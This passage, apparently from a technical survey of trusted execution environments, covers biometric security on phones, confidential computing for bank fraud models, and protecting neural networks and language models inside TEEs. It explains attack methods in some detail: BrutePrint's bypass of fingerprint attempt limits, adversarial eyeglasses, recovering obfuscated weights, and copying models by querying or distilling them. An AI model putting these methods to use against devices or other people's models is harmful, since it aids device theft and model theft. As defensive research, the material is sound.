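Some articles credit TrustZone with protecting Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint system. In *Research on ARM TrustZone* (2018), Li, Xia and Chen wrote that Apple used TrustZone to protect Touch ID in the iPhone 5s. They also dated the phone to 2009, but it was released in 2013.

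Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a subsystem with a dedicated processor, its own boot code and its own small operating system. Every iPhone since the 5s has one. TrustZone's secure world, by contrast, alternates with Android on the same cores. The Secure Enclave also has little in common with an SGX enclave, despite the similar name, because any developer can create an SGX enclave.

The main processor carries data from the fingerprint sensor to the Secure Enclave but can't read it, because the sensor and the Enclave encrypt it with a key they negotiate for each session. MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) reported this arrangement in the first phones with Touch ID. The fingerprint template, according to Apple, omits the fine detail needed to reconstruct the print, and it never leaves the device.

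A separate processor also helps against several attacks that work on TrustZone. Malware can't run on the same core as the protected code, which rules out side channels that depend on sharing a core. Monitoring circuits stop the Secure Enclave's clock if the voltage or frequency leaves the safe range, which guards against the kind of manipulation CLKSCREW used. Apple also encrypts and authenticates the Secure Enclave's memory. Since the A11 chip of 2017, it has added a tree of counters rooted in on-chip storage, much like the one in the first SGX processors, to stop attackers from restoring old memory contents.

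Face recognition needs a neural network, which a small, slow security processor is poorly suited to running. In the A11 to A13 chips, Apple built a neural accelerator into the Secure Enclave. Since the A14, ordinary and protected work have shared the main processor's accelerator. A hardware controller switches the accelerator between the two and resets its state each time. This part of Apple's design resembles TrustZone's two worlds, except that hardware makes the switch instead of monitor software.

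### The HTC phone that saved fingerprints in an ordinary file

In 2015, researchers at the security company FireEye reported that the HTC One Max saved an image of the user's fingerprint in a file that any app could read. The phone replaced the image each time someone used the sensor, so a malicious app could collect each new print. HTC fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

HTC's software had put the image outside the secure world, so an attacker did not have to defeat TrustZone to get it. The researchers also found that some phone makers had not reserved the sensor for the secure world. On those phones, malware that controlled the kernel could read fingerprints directly from the sensor, even if the phone protected its fingerprint templates well.

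Android's rules soon banned such designs for sensors that apps could use. Biometric Update's *Google updates Android 6.0 requirements for fingerprint sensors* reported in October 2015 that phones had to match fingerprints in a TEE, or on a chip with a secure channel to one, and encrypt all identifiable fingerprint data.

### BrutePrint: attempts that the phone did not count

Any fingerprint sensor occasionally accepts the wrong finger. Android requires a false acceptance rate below 0.002%, or one in 50,000. This low rate is of little use if an attacker can keep trying, so Android also requires the phone to ask for the PIN after at most 20 failures. Someone who tries 20 random fingers therefore has less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting in.

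In 2023, Yu Chen and Yiling He published BrutePrint, an attack that removed the limit on fingerprint attempts. The attacker opens a stolen phone and connects a circuit board, made from about $15 of parts, between the fingerprint sensor and the processor. The board sends the phone one fingerprint image after another from a database. A neural network has already adjusted the images to look like the output of that phone model's sensor.

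Chen and He found two ways around the limit on failed fingerprint attempts. One corrupted the data at the right moment, so that the phone canceled the attempt as a sensor error before counting it as a failure. The other worked on phones that kept comparing fingerprints while locked out and revealed whether one had matched.

Of the ten phones tested, the eight that ran Android or Huawei's HarmonyOS, from Xiaomi, Vivo, OnePlus, Oppo, Samsung and Huawei, allowed unlimited attempts. The two iPhones, an SE and a 7, allowed 15 attempts instead of five. The board could not feed images to the iPhones because they encrypt the connection to the sensor.

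Chen and He report that unlocking a vulnerable phone takes about 3 to 14 hours with one enrolled finger, and under 3 hours with the maximum number. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. At one attempt per second, 50,000 attempts take just under 14 hours. If the customer has enrolled five fingers, each image has five chances to match, and the time falls to about 2.8 hours.

An attacker who has opened the phone can target the sensor's connection without reading the biometric template. TrustZone can stop the kernel from using that connection, but it can't protect the wire from physical access. Encrypting the connection, as Apple does, protects against this attack.

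The attempt limit is easier to fix. The phone should count each attempt before it compares the fingerprints, so that canceling an attempt can't prevent it from being counted. Apple's phones do this for passcodes, using a separate storage chip that raises its counter before checking the passcode. Android's current rules require a limit on fingerprint attempts but only "strongly recommend" enforcing it entirely inside the TEE.

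### Fake fingers and adversarial faces

A thief who lifts the customer's fingerprint from a glass and molds a copy in glue may pass the phone's fingerprint check without attacking its software or opening its case. This can happen even when the sensor and the trusted application both work correctly. Android therefore has separate requirements for resistance to fakes and for architectural security, the Android Open Source Project's term for resistance to a compromised kernel.

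| Class | Highest overall acceptance rate for fakes and impostors | Limit for the more sophisticated fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |

Even Class 3 sensors accept fakes far more often than they accept a random person's finger. If each try with a copy had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of five tries would succeed about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a poor copy tends to fail every time. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported criticism that a "strong" sensor should accept only about 1% of fakes. Checks that the finger or face belongs to a living person would help, but Android recommends them without requiring them.

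Adversarial images cause the same problem for face recognition. An attacker designs a pattern that makes a neural network give the wrong output. In a toy example, the network reduces a face to two numbers, and the phone accepts a face if its numbers are less than 1 unit from the template. The customer's template is (3, 4). The attacker's face gives (5, 4), which is 2 units away, so the phone rejects it. The attacker then puts on glasses with a printed pattern that changes the result to (3.5, 4.2), which is about 0.5 units away, so the phone unlocks. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used printed eyeglass frames to make face recognition systems identify the wearers as other people.

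A TEE stops an attacker from sending an adversarial image directly to the network from the kernel. Such images are easier to make than adversarial glasses, because the attacker controls every pixel and doesn't have to allow for lighting or the angle of the head. Hiding the network's weights also helps, since an attacker with a private copy could test thousands of patterns on it. But the TEE can't detect an adversarial pattern in front of the camera. The network has to resist such patterns, or the phone needs other evidence, such as readings from a depth sensor.

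### Approving the payment that the customer sees

Even when the fingerprint match is genuine, malware can still change the payee before the secure world signs the message. The token shows that the customer touched the sensor, but not what was on the screen at the time.

Face recognition adds a risk because the customer might match just by looking at her phone. By default, Android requires an extra confirmation, such as pressing a button. It also recommends preventing a compromised kernel from faking the press, for example by connecting a physical button directly to a secure chip.

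Android Protected Confirmation, which Google (2018) introduced with Android 9, addresses the larger gap with a working version of the secure display that Arm had proposed for its hypothetical phone. A trusted application takes over the screen, shows the text of the payment and waits for the customer to approve it. Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes the result as trustworthy even if the Linux kernel has been compromised.

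Google's *ConfirmationPrompt* explains how a bank would use it:

1. When the customer sets up the app, Keystore creates a key that can sign only confirmed messages. The bank checks the key's attestation certificates, which record that restriction, and saves the public key.
2. For each payment, the bank sends the app a nonce, and the app passes it to the trusted application with the text to display.
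3. If the customer approves, the trusted application returns the text and the nonce in a form that the special key will sign.
4. The bank checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the text with the payment it is about to make.

The last comparison is essential because malware can make the secure screen display "Do you like music?", and the customer may well approve. The bank would then receive a valid signature on text that doesn't match any payment.

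The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* also requires that nothing cover the secure screen. The phone must ignore input for at least one second after the screen appears, so that a customer who is tapping quickly doesn't approve by accident. The screen doesn't rotate, because malware could use rotation to place the buttons misleadingly.

Li and colleagues also ask how the customer can tell a secure screen from an imitation. They suggest a light that only the secure world can switch on, or a picture the customer has chosen in advance. For payments, an imitation does limited harm because it can't produce the signature. An imitation that asks for a PIN is more dangerous, since the customer would be typing the PIN into malware.

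Few apps or phones supported Android Protected Confirmation. Google made it optional, and the Pixel 3 was the first phone to have it. TechTarget reported that the Royal Bank of Canada was developing money transfers that would use it. A later Android Open Source Project code change, *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, announced that Google was retiring the interface because of low adoption by app developers and high costs for phone makers. Each maker had to write and maintain its own display software for the secure world, with no shared version to start from.

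The feature's status has since been unclear. *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, a change in OmniROM's version of Android, removed the retirement notice from the app interface and called it an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's developer page did not mark the feature as retired in February 2026. Either way, a bank can't count on its customers having the feature.

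Most banking apps therefore have to rely on a Keystore key that requires a biometric match. The Android developers who proposed retiring Protected Confirmation acknowledged that such keys are less secure but more widely available. Malware cannot copy these keys or use them without a match, but it can still substitute a different payment for the one the user meant to approve, and the bank's fraud model has to catch it.

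### How several banks can train one fraud model

Criminals often move stolen money through several banks. One bank might see an account receive 40 small payments and send the total elsewhere, and a second might see a large deposit followed by a cash withdrawal. Each pattern looks fairly ordinary alone, but together they suggest money laundering. Privacy law and competition keep the banks from simply exchanging their records.

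With SGX, the banks can agree on a training program and run it in an enclave on a rented server. Each bank checks the enclave's quote before sending it any records. The enclave trains the model on all the records and releases only the result, so neither the cloud provider nor the other banks can read a bank's records.

Every bank has to inspect the program first, in case it reveals one bank's customers to another. A dishonest or careless bank could also submit false records that train the model to ignore certain payments.

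In federated learning, each bank keeps its records and trains a copy of the model on them. It sends only its changes to the weights to a central program, which averages the changes from all the banks. These changes can still reveal information about customers, so the central program can run in an enclave that hides each bank's contribution.

Even then, the average can reveal what a bank submitted. Suppose the only two banks taking part submit changes of 0.2 and 0.6 for one weight, and the enclave publishes the average, 0.4. The first bank can double the average and subtract its own 0.2 to learn that the other submitted 0.6. With ten banks, this is much harder unless nine of them cooperate.

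### What financial companies have deployed

Most of the public evidence comes from vendors. Intel's *The State of Confidential Computing* calls SGX the most researched and "battle-tested" TEE in data centers and lists financial services among the industries that benefit most. But the users it names, Leidos and BeeKeeperAI, work on clinical trials and medical models, and it gives no measurements for either company.

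Consilient, which sells anti-money-laundering software, announced a service with Intel in 2020. The service uses federated learning, with SGX enclaves to protect the model and the data at each bank. The companies promoted their own product as a way to reduce false alarms, which take up much of bank investigators' time.

In 2025 Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, reported a trial with 13 banks in which a jointly trained model was twice as good at finding known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data. The test used ten million artificial transactions, and real criminals may be less predictable. The trial also measured the benefit of training on more data, not the security of the hardware. Swift worked with Google Cloud, whose confidential computing service protects whole virtual machines and does not use SGX.

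SGX has a narrower use in key custody, the holding of keys that control customers' digital assets. Fireblocks, a custody company, splits each signing key into several shares and keeps its own shares in SGX enclaves. The program is small and its secrets are short, so it is closer to what Intel designed SGX for than a large training job is. Splitting the key also limits the damage from the interposer attacks on server SGX, because someone who breaks into one enclave gets only one share, which isn't enough to move any money.

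### MammothDP: what the finished model reveals

The model released from the banks' enclave may leak a customer's record even if the enclave itself never does. A decision tree with a branch that fits only one unusual customer can reveal something about that customer to anyone who has the tree. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) combine a TEE with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal about any one record. They designed the system mainly for health data, but it trains boosted decision trees, which are also common in fraud detection. In boosting, each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

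Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. A training method M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε is the privacy budget. Kirschte and colleagues aim for an ε of at most 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, adding or removing one payment can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The method achieves this by choosing each tree's questions at random, without looking at the data, and adding random noise to the values at the ends of the branches.

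This guarantee covers the model but not the time it takes to train. The researchers trained 500 unprotected models on samples of three records, and more on samples with one record added or removed. From training time alone, they recognized 29% of the runs on one of the two datasets while misidentifying only 0.2% of the others. With an ε of 0.1, the model itself would have allowed a detection rate of only about 0.22%. Such small samples make this an extreme case, but the result shows that a side channel can cancel the mathematical guarantee.

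To close it, the researchers rewrote the training program to process every record and every branch in a fixed order, like the oblivious version of the bank's decision tree. They also replaced ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because an attacker could measure differences in how long it takes. On one Intel processor, a multiplication usually takes 4 clock cycles but can take more than 200 if a number is extremely close to zero.

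The number of records is harder to hide, because a larger dataset takes longer to process. Each data owner therefore adds a random number of dummy records, about 10,000 on average in the researchers' example. For a dataset of 120,000 records, that is about 8% more work.

### Counting a training run before it starts

An administrator can also reset the privacy budget by restoring an old sealed file, as with the fraud enclave's daily query count. Suppose the budget allows one query about the banks' records, such as the average loss per fraud. The true figure is $400, but the enclave adds noise and returns $430. The administrator resets the budget before each new query and gets $365, then $410. With enough repetitions, the noise averages out and the administrator learns the true figure.

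An earlier system, ElephantDP, prevented this by recording each run in a store that the administrator can't reset. But it updated the record only after the computation, so an administrator could let the computation run, measure its timing, stop the TEE before it saved anything, and repeat the process without limit. The phones in the BrutePrint study had a similar flaw because they checked a fingerprint before counting the attempt.

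MammothDP updates the record first. It computes a new tag from the previous tag and the new input:

new tag = hash(old tag, input)

The TEE writes the new tag to the protected store before it starts training. If the server crashes partway, the TEE can repeat the run only with the same input, because any other input would give a different tag. It also reuses the same random numbers, so the administrator can't average out the noise by repeating the run. The store can be simple, such as the memory in a TPM, but the scheme fails if the administrator can reset it.

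### Speed, accuracy and the unit of privacy

Kirschte and colleagues tested MammothDP in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, not in SGX. A program that searches compiled code for side channels ran each component on 100 random inputs and found no leaks.

Hiding the timing adds the most overhead. It made training 1.6 to 69.4 times slower than the ordinary version of the same method, depending on the size of the task. Rollback protection adds about 5 seconds to each training call. Training a single tree on a million records takes about 8 seconds, so 6,000 trees, the study's usual maximum, would take around 13 hours. A bank that retrains its fraud model every week could accept that training time.

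The researchers also report that training one tree in a TEE with rollback protection takes 5.3 to 5.7 seconds, compared with 29 to 865 seconds for multiparty computation, which spreads the work over several servers so that none of them has the data. But the TEE figure is for the version that doesn't hide its timing, so the comparison somewhat favors the TEE.

The effect on accuracy is less settled. Choosing the number of trees by trial and error would use up privacy budget, so MammothDP monitors the noisy training values and stops adding trees when more seem unlikely to help. This clearly improved predictions of quantities, such as insurance costs. It helped yes-or-no predictions, the kind a fraud model makes, only under the strictest privacy settings. One of the five test datasets contained about 120,000 credit records, but none contained payment fraud. Fraud is rare, so noise large enough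 to hide one payment could also obscure much of what the model learns from the few fraudulent ones.

A bank would also have to decide what counts as a record, because the guarantee covers one row of data. If each row is a payment and a customer has made 500 of them, an ε of 0.1 per row becomes 50 for that customer, which gives practically no protection. The banks could instead summarize each customer in a single row before training. A customer with accounts at three banks would still have three rows, and the banks could merge them only by matching their customer lists inside the TEE.

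## Running an AI model inside: memory, speed and splitting the network

The decision trees in the bank's fraud model fit in almost any TEE, but a language model may not. A model with 8 billion weights, a size that developers run on phones and laptops, takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per weight. Storing each weight in 4 bits halves that to 4 gigabytes but slightly reduces accuracy.

| Protected memory | Size | Model at 8 bits per weight | Model at 4 bits per weight |
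|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX, usable part of the EPC | 94 MB | 85 times too large | 43 times too large |
| Server SGX, per processor | Up to 512 GB | Fills 1.6% | Fills 0.8% |
| Secure world of a phone or similar device | About 16 MB | 500 times too large | 250 times too large |

The figure for phones comes from *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020). Phone makers can reserve more memory for the secure world, but that leaves less for ordinary apps. Even the best-equipped phones have only about 24 gigabytes in total, according to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A model also needs working space, so that paper's 8-gigabyte model needed 8.4 gigabytes with a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

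### Two million pages for one token

Moving pages in and out of the EPC works well for a program that keeps returning to the same few pages. But a typical language model goes through all its weights, in the same order, for every token it generates. By the time an enclave with 94 megabytes of EPC returns to the first weights, the kernel has usually moved them out to make room for later ones.

Eight gigabytes is about two million 4-kilobyte pages, so each token would require about two million page loads. If each load takes 10 microseconds, moving pages alone would take 20 seconds per token.

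Much smaller networks already had this problem. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) ran VGG16, an image-recognition network of about 500 megabytes, on an early SGX processor and found a large overhead from paging.

### The cost of losing the graphics processor

Most layers of a neural network multiply their input by a large table of weights, and a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of these multiplications at once. SGX does not protect the GPU, so a network that stays inside an enclave has to run on the main processor.

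*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) compared the speed of neural networks inside an enclave and on an unprotected GPU, using a desktop computer with an early form of SGX. VGG16 processed 1.55 images per second in the enclave and 103 on the GPU, or 66 times as many. For two smaller networks, the GPU was about 38 and 75 times faster.

Those figures reflect both the loss of the GPU and the shortage of memory. Dong, Feng and Wang (2025), in *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design*, ran language models in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. Their server had 510 gigabytes of protected memory, so paging was not a problem, but an unprotected GPU was still about 9 to 13 times faster.

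### DarkneTZ: hiding the last layers

One way to get some of this speed back is to split the network, keeping the sensitive part in the TEE and running the rest on faster hardware outside.

In 2020, DarkneTZ split a network using TrustZone, running the first layers in the normal world and the last layers in a trusted application. Mo and colleagues wanted to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one person's photograph, was in the training data. They protected the last layers because these retain more about individual training examples, while first layers tend to detect general features such as colors.

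On a development board similar to a phone, hiding only the last layer increased the running time by 3% and reduced the attacker's success to the level of random guessing. Filling all the available secure memory with layers increased it by up to 10%.

This design leaves most of the weights in ordinary memory. If the developer of the face-recognition model from the TrustZone example used it, anyone who controlled the phone's kernel could copy every layer except the last few.

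### Slalom: borrowing a GPU without revealing the input

Slalom uses SGX to solve a different problem. A customer sends private data to a server, and the enclave uses the server's GPU without revealing the data to whoever controls it. The method relies on the fact that multiplying by a table of weights is a linear operation. If W is the table, x the input and r any other list of numbers, then

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

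In a small example, the input is x = (3, 5) and the layer has four weights, with 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second. The correct output is (2 × 3 + 1 × 5, 1 × 3 + 3 × 5) = (11, 18). The enclave obtains it as follows:

1. Before the customer's data arrive, the enclave picks random numbers r = (40, 17). It computes Wr = (97, 91) and stores the result in encrypted form.
2. When the input arrives, the enclave adds r and sends the GPU x + r = (43, 22).
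3. The GPU returns W(x + r) = (108, 109).
4. The enclave subtracts Wr and gets (11, 18).

With ordinary addition, a very large or very small x + r would reveal something about x. Slalom therefore keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by the prime number 16,777,213. Every remainder is then equally likely, whatever x is.

Between these multiplications, a network applies non-linear functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The trick doesn't work for these functions. For example, applying this one to the sum of −5 and 8 gives 3, but applying it to each number before adding gives 0 + 8 = 8. The enclave therefore computes the non-linear functions itself, which is practical because they make up only about 1.5% of the work in VGG16.

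The enclave still has to do a full multiplication to compute Wr, but Slalom does this ahead of time. This suits a service whose requests come in bursts, because the enclave can prepare during the idle periods. A server that is busy all day has no spare time to prepare.

Reusing r would save that work, but it is unsafe because if the enclave sends x + r and later y + r, anyone can subtract them and learn x − y. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a worse result in a system that also hid the weights by shuffling them. The system saved work by drawing its random numbers from a fixed, precomputed set, so an attacker could cancel them out, undo the shuffling one layer at a time and recover all the weights.

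### Checking the GPU's answer

A dishonest server could return false results, so the enclave checks each one with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. It picks secret numbers in advance, say s = (4, 7), and uses them to combine the two rows of weights:

4 × (2, 1) + 7 × (1, 3) = (15, 25)

For the correct output, the sum from the output, 4 × 11 + 7 × 18 = 170, matches the sum from the input, 15 × 3 + 25 × 5 = 170. If the GPU's answer had led to (11, 19), the first sum would be 177, and the enclave would reject it. The false output (18, 14) would pass, since 4 × 18 + 7 × 14 is also 170, but an attacker who doesn't know s could find it only by luck. With Slalom's settings, a false result for a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

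The check saves nothing in a layer with four weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, but the check needs only 8,192 multiplications. The enclave can also discard the weights once it has prepared the combined rows, which reduces the memory VGG16 needs from 550 megabytes to 36.

Tramèr and Boneh tested their method on several image networks. It was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the enclave when it only checked the results, and 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the inputs.

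Slalom does not hide the weights, because the GPU needs them to do the multiplication. It therefore suits a provider that runs its own model, or a public one, on customers' private data. If the bank used it on a rented server, the server's operator could not read the payments but could copy the fraud model.

### What a public model gives away

Split designs that try to hide the weights assume that the exposed part is of little use without the hidden part. Zhang and colleagues object that attackers can use public models to make up for the hidden part. Developers usually start with a public network already trained on general data and adjust its weights with their own data.

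Suppose four weights of the public model are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and training on private data changes them to 11, 20, 32 and 41. A split design hides only the fourth weight. The attacker copies 11, 20 and 32 from ordinary memory and uses the public value, 40, for the fourth. This gives the attacker a nearly correct copy without querying the private model.

To test each of five designs, the researchers started with a public network, inserted all the weights they could get from outside the TEE, and trained the result on the private model's answers to a small number of queries. They used three networks and four sets of images, which made 12 tests for each design. The table gives the average over all 12 tests and the results for one of them, in which the network ResNet-18 sorts pictures into 100 categories.

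| Design | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy, one test | Average accuracy, relative to protecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 times |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 times |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 times |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% | 3.91 times |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% | 3.76 times |
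| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, with the other layers obfuscated | 78.5% | 4.28 times |
| TEESlice, the researchers' remedy | Everything trained on private data | 10.9% | 1.23 times |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 15.4% | 1 |

ShadowNet's obfuscation was meant to make the exposed weights useless, but researchers recovered 95% of them by comparing them with the public model. On average, attacks on ShadowNet worked as well as attacks on an unprotected model.

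The results also undermine DarkneTZ's original claim about membership inference. In the same test, an attacker correctly judged whether a picture was in the training data 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mo and colleagues had tested attacks on the exposed layers, but this attacker first built a good copy of the whole network and then examined the copy.

Moving more layers into the TEE usually helps only once most of the network is inside. The four designs with an adjustable split needed on average between 82% and 95% of the computation in the TEE to reduce copying to the level of full protection. The required share also varied unpredictably. With DarkneTZ's approach, one network needed 39% for one set of images and 100% for another, so a developer would have to run the attacks to find the right share.

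All these tests used private models that started from public ones. Attackers would have less information about a network that a bank trained from scratch, although they could still copy every exposed layer exactly.

### TEESlice: splitting before training

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of steps in the earlier designs, which trained the whole network on private data before splitting it. By then, private information had spread through all the layers. TEESlice splits the network before training on private data. It attaches small private "slices" between the layers of a public network and trains only the slices, leaving the public network's weights unchanged. The training program repeatedly removes the least important slices, as long as the network stays accurate enough.

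TEESlice runs the slices in the TEE and the public layers' multiplications on the GPU, so the exposed weights are ones anybody could download. The numbers that pass between layers could still reveal something about the slices, and TEESlice hides and checks them with Slalom's methods.

On average, the TEE did about 5% of the computation. On the desktop computer with SGX, VGG16's replacement processed 42 to 73 images per second, compared with 1.55 when the whole network ran in the enclave. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.34%, excluding one old network whose accuracy TEESlice improved.

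A developer has to train the model this way from the start and needs a public network good enough to build on. This may suit the face-recognition developer, but it doesn't help an AI company whose main asset is a large model it trained itself, because all of that model's weights are private.

### Amulet: obfuscating every weight

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) returned to obfuscation, but with much stronger mixing than ShadowNet's. The TEE obfuscates the whole model once and puts the result in ordinary memory. For each request, the TEE disguises the input, the GPU runs the entire obfuscated network, and the TEE removes the disguise from the output. The GPU therefore exchanges data with the TEE only twice per request, however many layers the network has.

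The idea works even with single numbers. If the input is 3 and the weight is 6, the correct output is 18. The TEE picks two secret numbers, 4 and 10. It multiplies the input by 4 to get 12, and stores the weight as 6 ÷ 4 × 10 = 15. The GPU multiplies 12 by 15 and gets 180, which is the correct output times 10. The next layer's stored weight includes a division by 10, so the disguised result can go straight into that layer. Amulet uses tables of random numbers instead of single numbers, so each stored weight combines many real ones.

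Non-linear functions would give wrong results on numbers that Amulet has mixed together. Before each of these functions, Amulet turns the mixture into a shuffled list, with each number multiplied by secret positive factors. Replacing negative numbers with zero works correctly on this list, and Amulet mixes the numbers again afterwards.

In tests of 12 networks on a laptop with early SGX and an ordinary GPU, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected network on the same GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave. Accuracy did not change. Amulet increased the size of ResNet-152 from 223 megabytes to 677, and the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, needed about 0.7 seconds of preparation before each request. The language tests used a dataset for judging the sentiment of sentences. Generating a long answer could require new preparation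 for every token, which would be much slower unless the device had done it in advance.

Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the obfuscated weights reveal nothing at all about the real ones. The proof treats each layer separately and then argues that combining layers is safe. Their own formulas for language models show a small leak, however. In the part of the network that relates words to one another, an attacker can multiply two obfuscated tables so that the masks between them cancel. What remains is

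N⁻¹(AB)N

where A and B are the real tables and N is a secret one. A standard result in algebra is that this product has the same trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, as AB. The attacker therefore learns one exact fact about the real weights for each such pair. This is a long way from recovering them, but it might be enough to identify the public model that the developer started from.

Other obfuscation schemes have proved vulnerable. ArrowCloak was a response to earlier attacks that compared obfuscated weights with public ones. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) showed how to recover the weights it protects from the public model and the obfuscated copy, without querying the protected model. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presented a systematic attack on schemes built from the usual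 obfuscation steps and proposed two new steps to block it. ArrowCloak's lightweight masks are simpler than Amulet's mixing, so it isn't clear that the August attack would work against Amulet. But a developer who releases obfuscated weights can't recall them if someone later finds a better attack.

### TZ-LLM: a language model in the secure world

TZ-LLM avoids this risk by keeping the whole model in TrustZone's secure world. A straightforward implementation of this is extremely slow. Wang and colleagues started an 8-billion-weight model from scratch in the secure world of a small computer with a phone-class chip and gave it a 512-token prompt. Setup took 11.6 seconds, including up to 4.2 seconds to clear a continuous block of memory and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. The processor then took 164 seconds to work through the prompt before producing the first token of an answer.

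TZ-LLM reduces the setup time by having the trusted application load and decrypt later layers while it computes with the first ones. This is possible because a language model uses its layers in a known order. Secure memory grows as the weights arrive. Afterward, the application releases memory in reverse order, which keeps the remaining block contiguous, as TrustZone's memory controller requires. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay in memory for the next request.

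The other improvement is to use the chip's neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural networks. Ordinary apps need it too, so the two worlds have to take turns. The NPU's full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and putting it in the secure world would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. TZ-LLM leaves that driver in the normal world and adds about 1,000 lines to the secure world to start protected jobs and receive their results.

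In each switch, the secure driver first blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, then waits for any running job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to secure memory. If it gave access earlier, a hostile job that was already running could copy the weights.

TZ-LLM shortened the wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with the obvious approach. The fairest unprotected comparison is a system that also loads its weights from storage for each request. TZ-LLM's wait was on average 5% to 28% longer than that system's, and it generated tokens 1% to 5% more slowly. An unprotected model already in memory starts responding much sooner than TZ-LLM on short prompts.

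The developer still needs the device maker's cooperation, because TZ-LLM changes the trusted OS. TZ-LLM also does not try to defend against physical attacks, which are more serious for a model than for a fingerprint because every phone stores the same AI model. The attacker may be the phone's owner, who has unlimited time with it. A single owner with the right equipment could copy the unencrypted weights from memory and publish them.

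### Language models on server SGX and TDX

Servers no longer have the memory problem, and the remaining overhead is modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's language model Llama 2 on recent Xeon servers, using Gramine for SGX and a protected virtual machine for TDX. On a single processor, SGX reduced tokens per second by about 5% to 6%, and TDX by about 6% to 11%. Part of TDX's overhead comes from using a virtual machine, since an ordinary one was 2% to 5% slower than the bare server.

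Running the model on two processors at once raised TDX's overhead to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%. Each processor has its own memory and reaches the other's more slowly, but SGX presents the two as a single pool, so the program can't place data near the processor that uses it. Data that crosses between the processors must also be encrypted. For now, SGX is a good choice only for models that fit on one processor.

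These percentages compare protected and unprotected runs on the same main processor, so they do not include the speed lost by giving up a GPU. That loss matters less for a service with few requests, because a GPU is expensive to rent and would be idle much of the time. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a GPU with its own hardware protection could cost up to twice as much per token as TDX for small workloads, but that TDX's cost advantage disappears at about 128 simultaneous requests.

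Dong and colleagues reported that their smallest model ran more than twice as fast in TDX as on the same machine without protection. Encrypting memory can't make a processor faster, so the two setups probably differed in some other way.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker can work out a model from its outputs even when the TEE works perfectly, so the protection is narrower than vendors often imply when they say that a TEE "protects the model". Suppose the bank replaced its fraud model with a simple formula: the score is 5, plus 2 for every $1,000 in the payment, plus 3 if the payee is new. An attacker who can submit payments and read the scores needs three queries. A payment of almost nothing to a known payee scores 5, a payment of $1,000 to the same payee scores 7, and a payment of almost nothing to a new payee scores 8. These scores reveal all three numbers in the formula.

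Real networks have too many weights for this, so attackers usually train their own network on the answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works when the TEE protects the entire model and returns only the predicted category. Using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples, the copy of ResNet-18 reached 15% accuracy on the 100 categories, compared with 82% for the original. On a simpler task with faces, it reached 45%, compared with 91%. They say such attacks usually need tens of thousands of queries.

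The TEE therefore makes copying the model slower and less accurate but does not prevent it, as the designers of these systems generally say. Mao and colleagues, for example, aim only to ensure that an attacker learns no more than the model's answers reveal. A side channel can weaken even that guarantee, as TrEEStealer showed with decision trees.

Limiting queries is easier on a server, where the bank controls who can send payments to its fraud model, than on a phone. The owner of a phone can query its face-recognition model as often as they like without anyone noticing, unless the trusted application keeps a count of queries that the owner can't reset. Returning only the model's final choice also helps, and all 24 Android apps that Zhang and colleagues examined did this.

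A language model can't hide its output in this way, because the text is what customers pay for. Developers routinely train small models to imitate large ones, a process called distillation. Dong and colleagues tested several such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the smallest with 1.5 billion weights, and describe them as keeping much of the larger model's ability. Anyone who can collect enough answers from somebody else's model can try to distill it. The copy's weights differ from the original's, but that may not matter to a competitor, and it wouldn't matter to a fraudster who only wants to know which payments the bank will let through.

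## Isolating a whole virtual machine instead: TDX and Arm Realms

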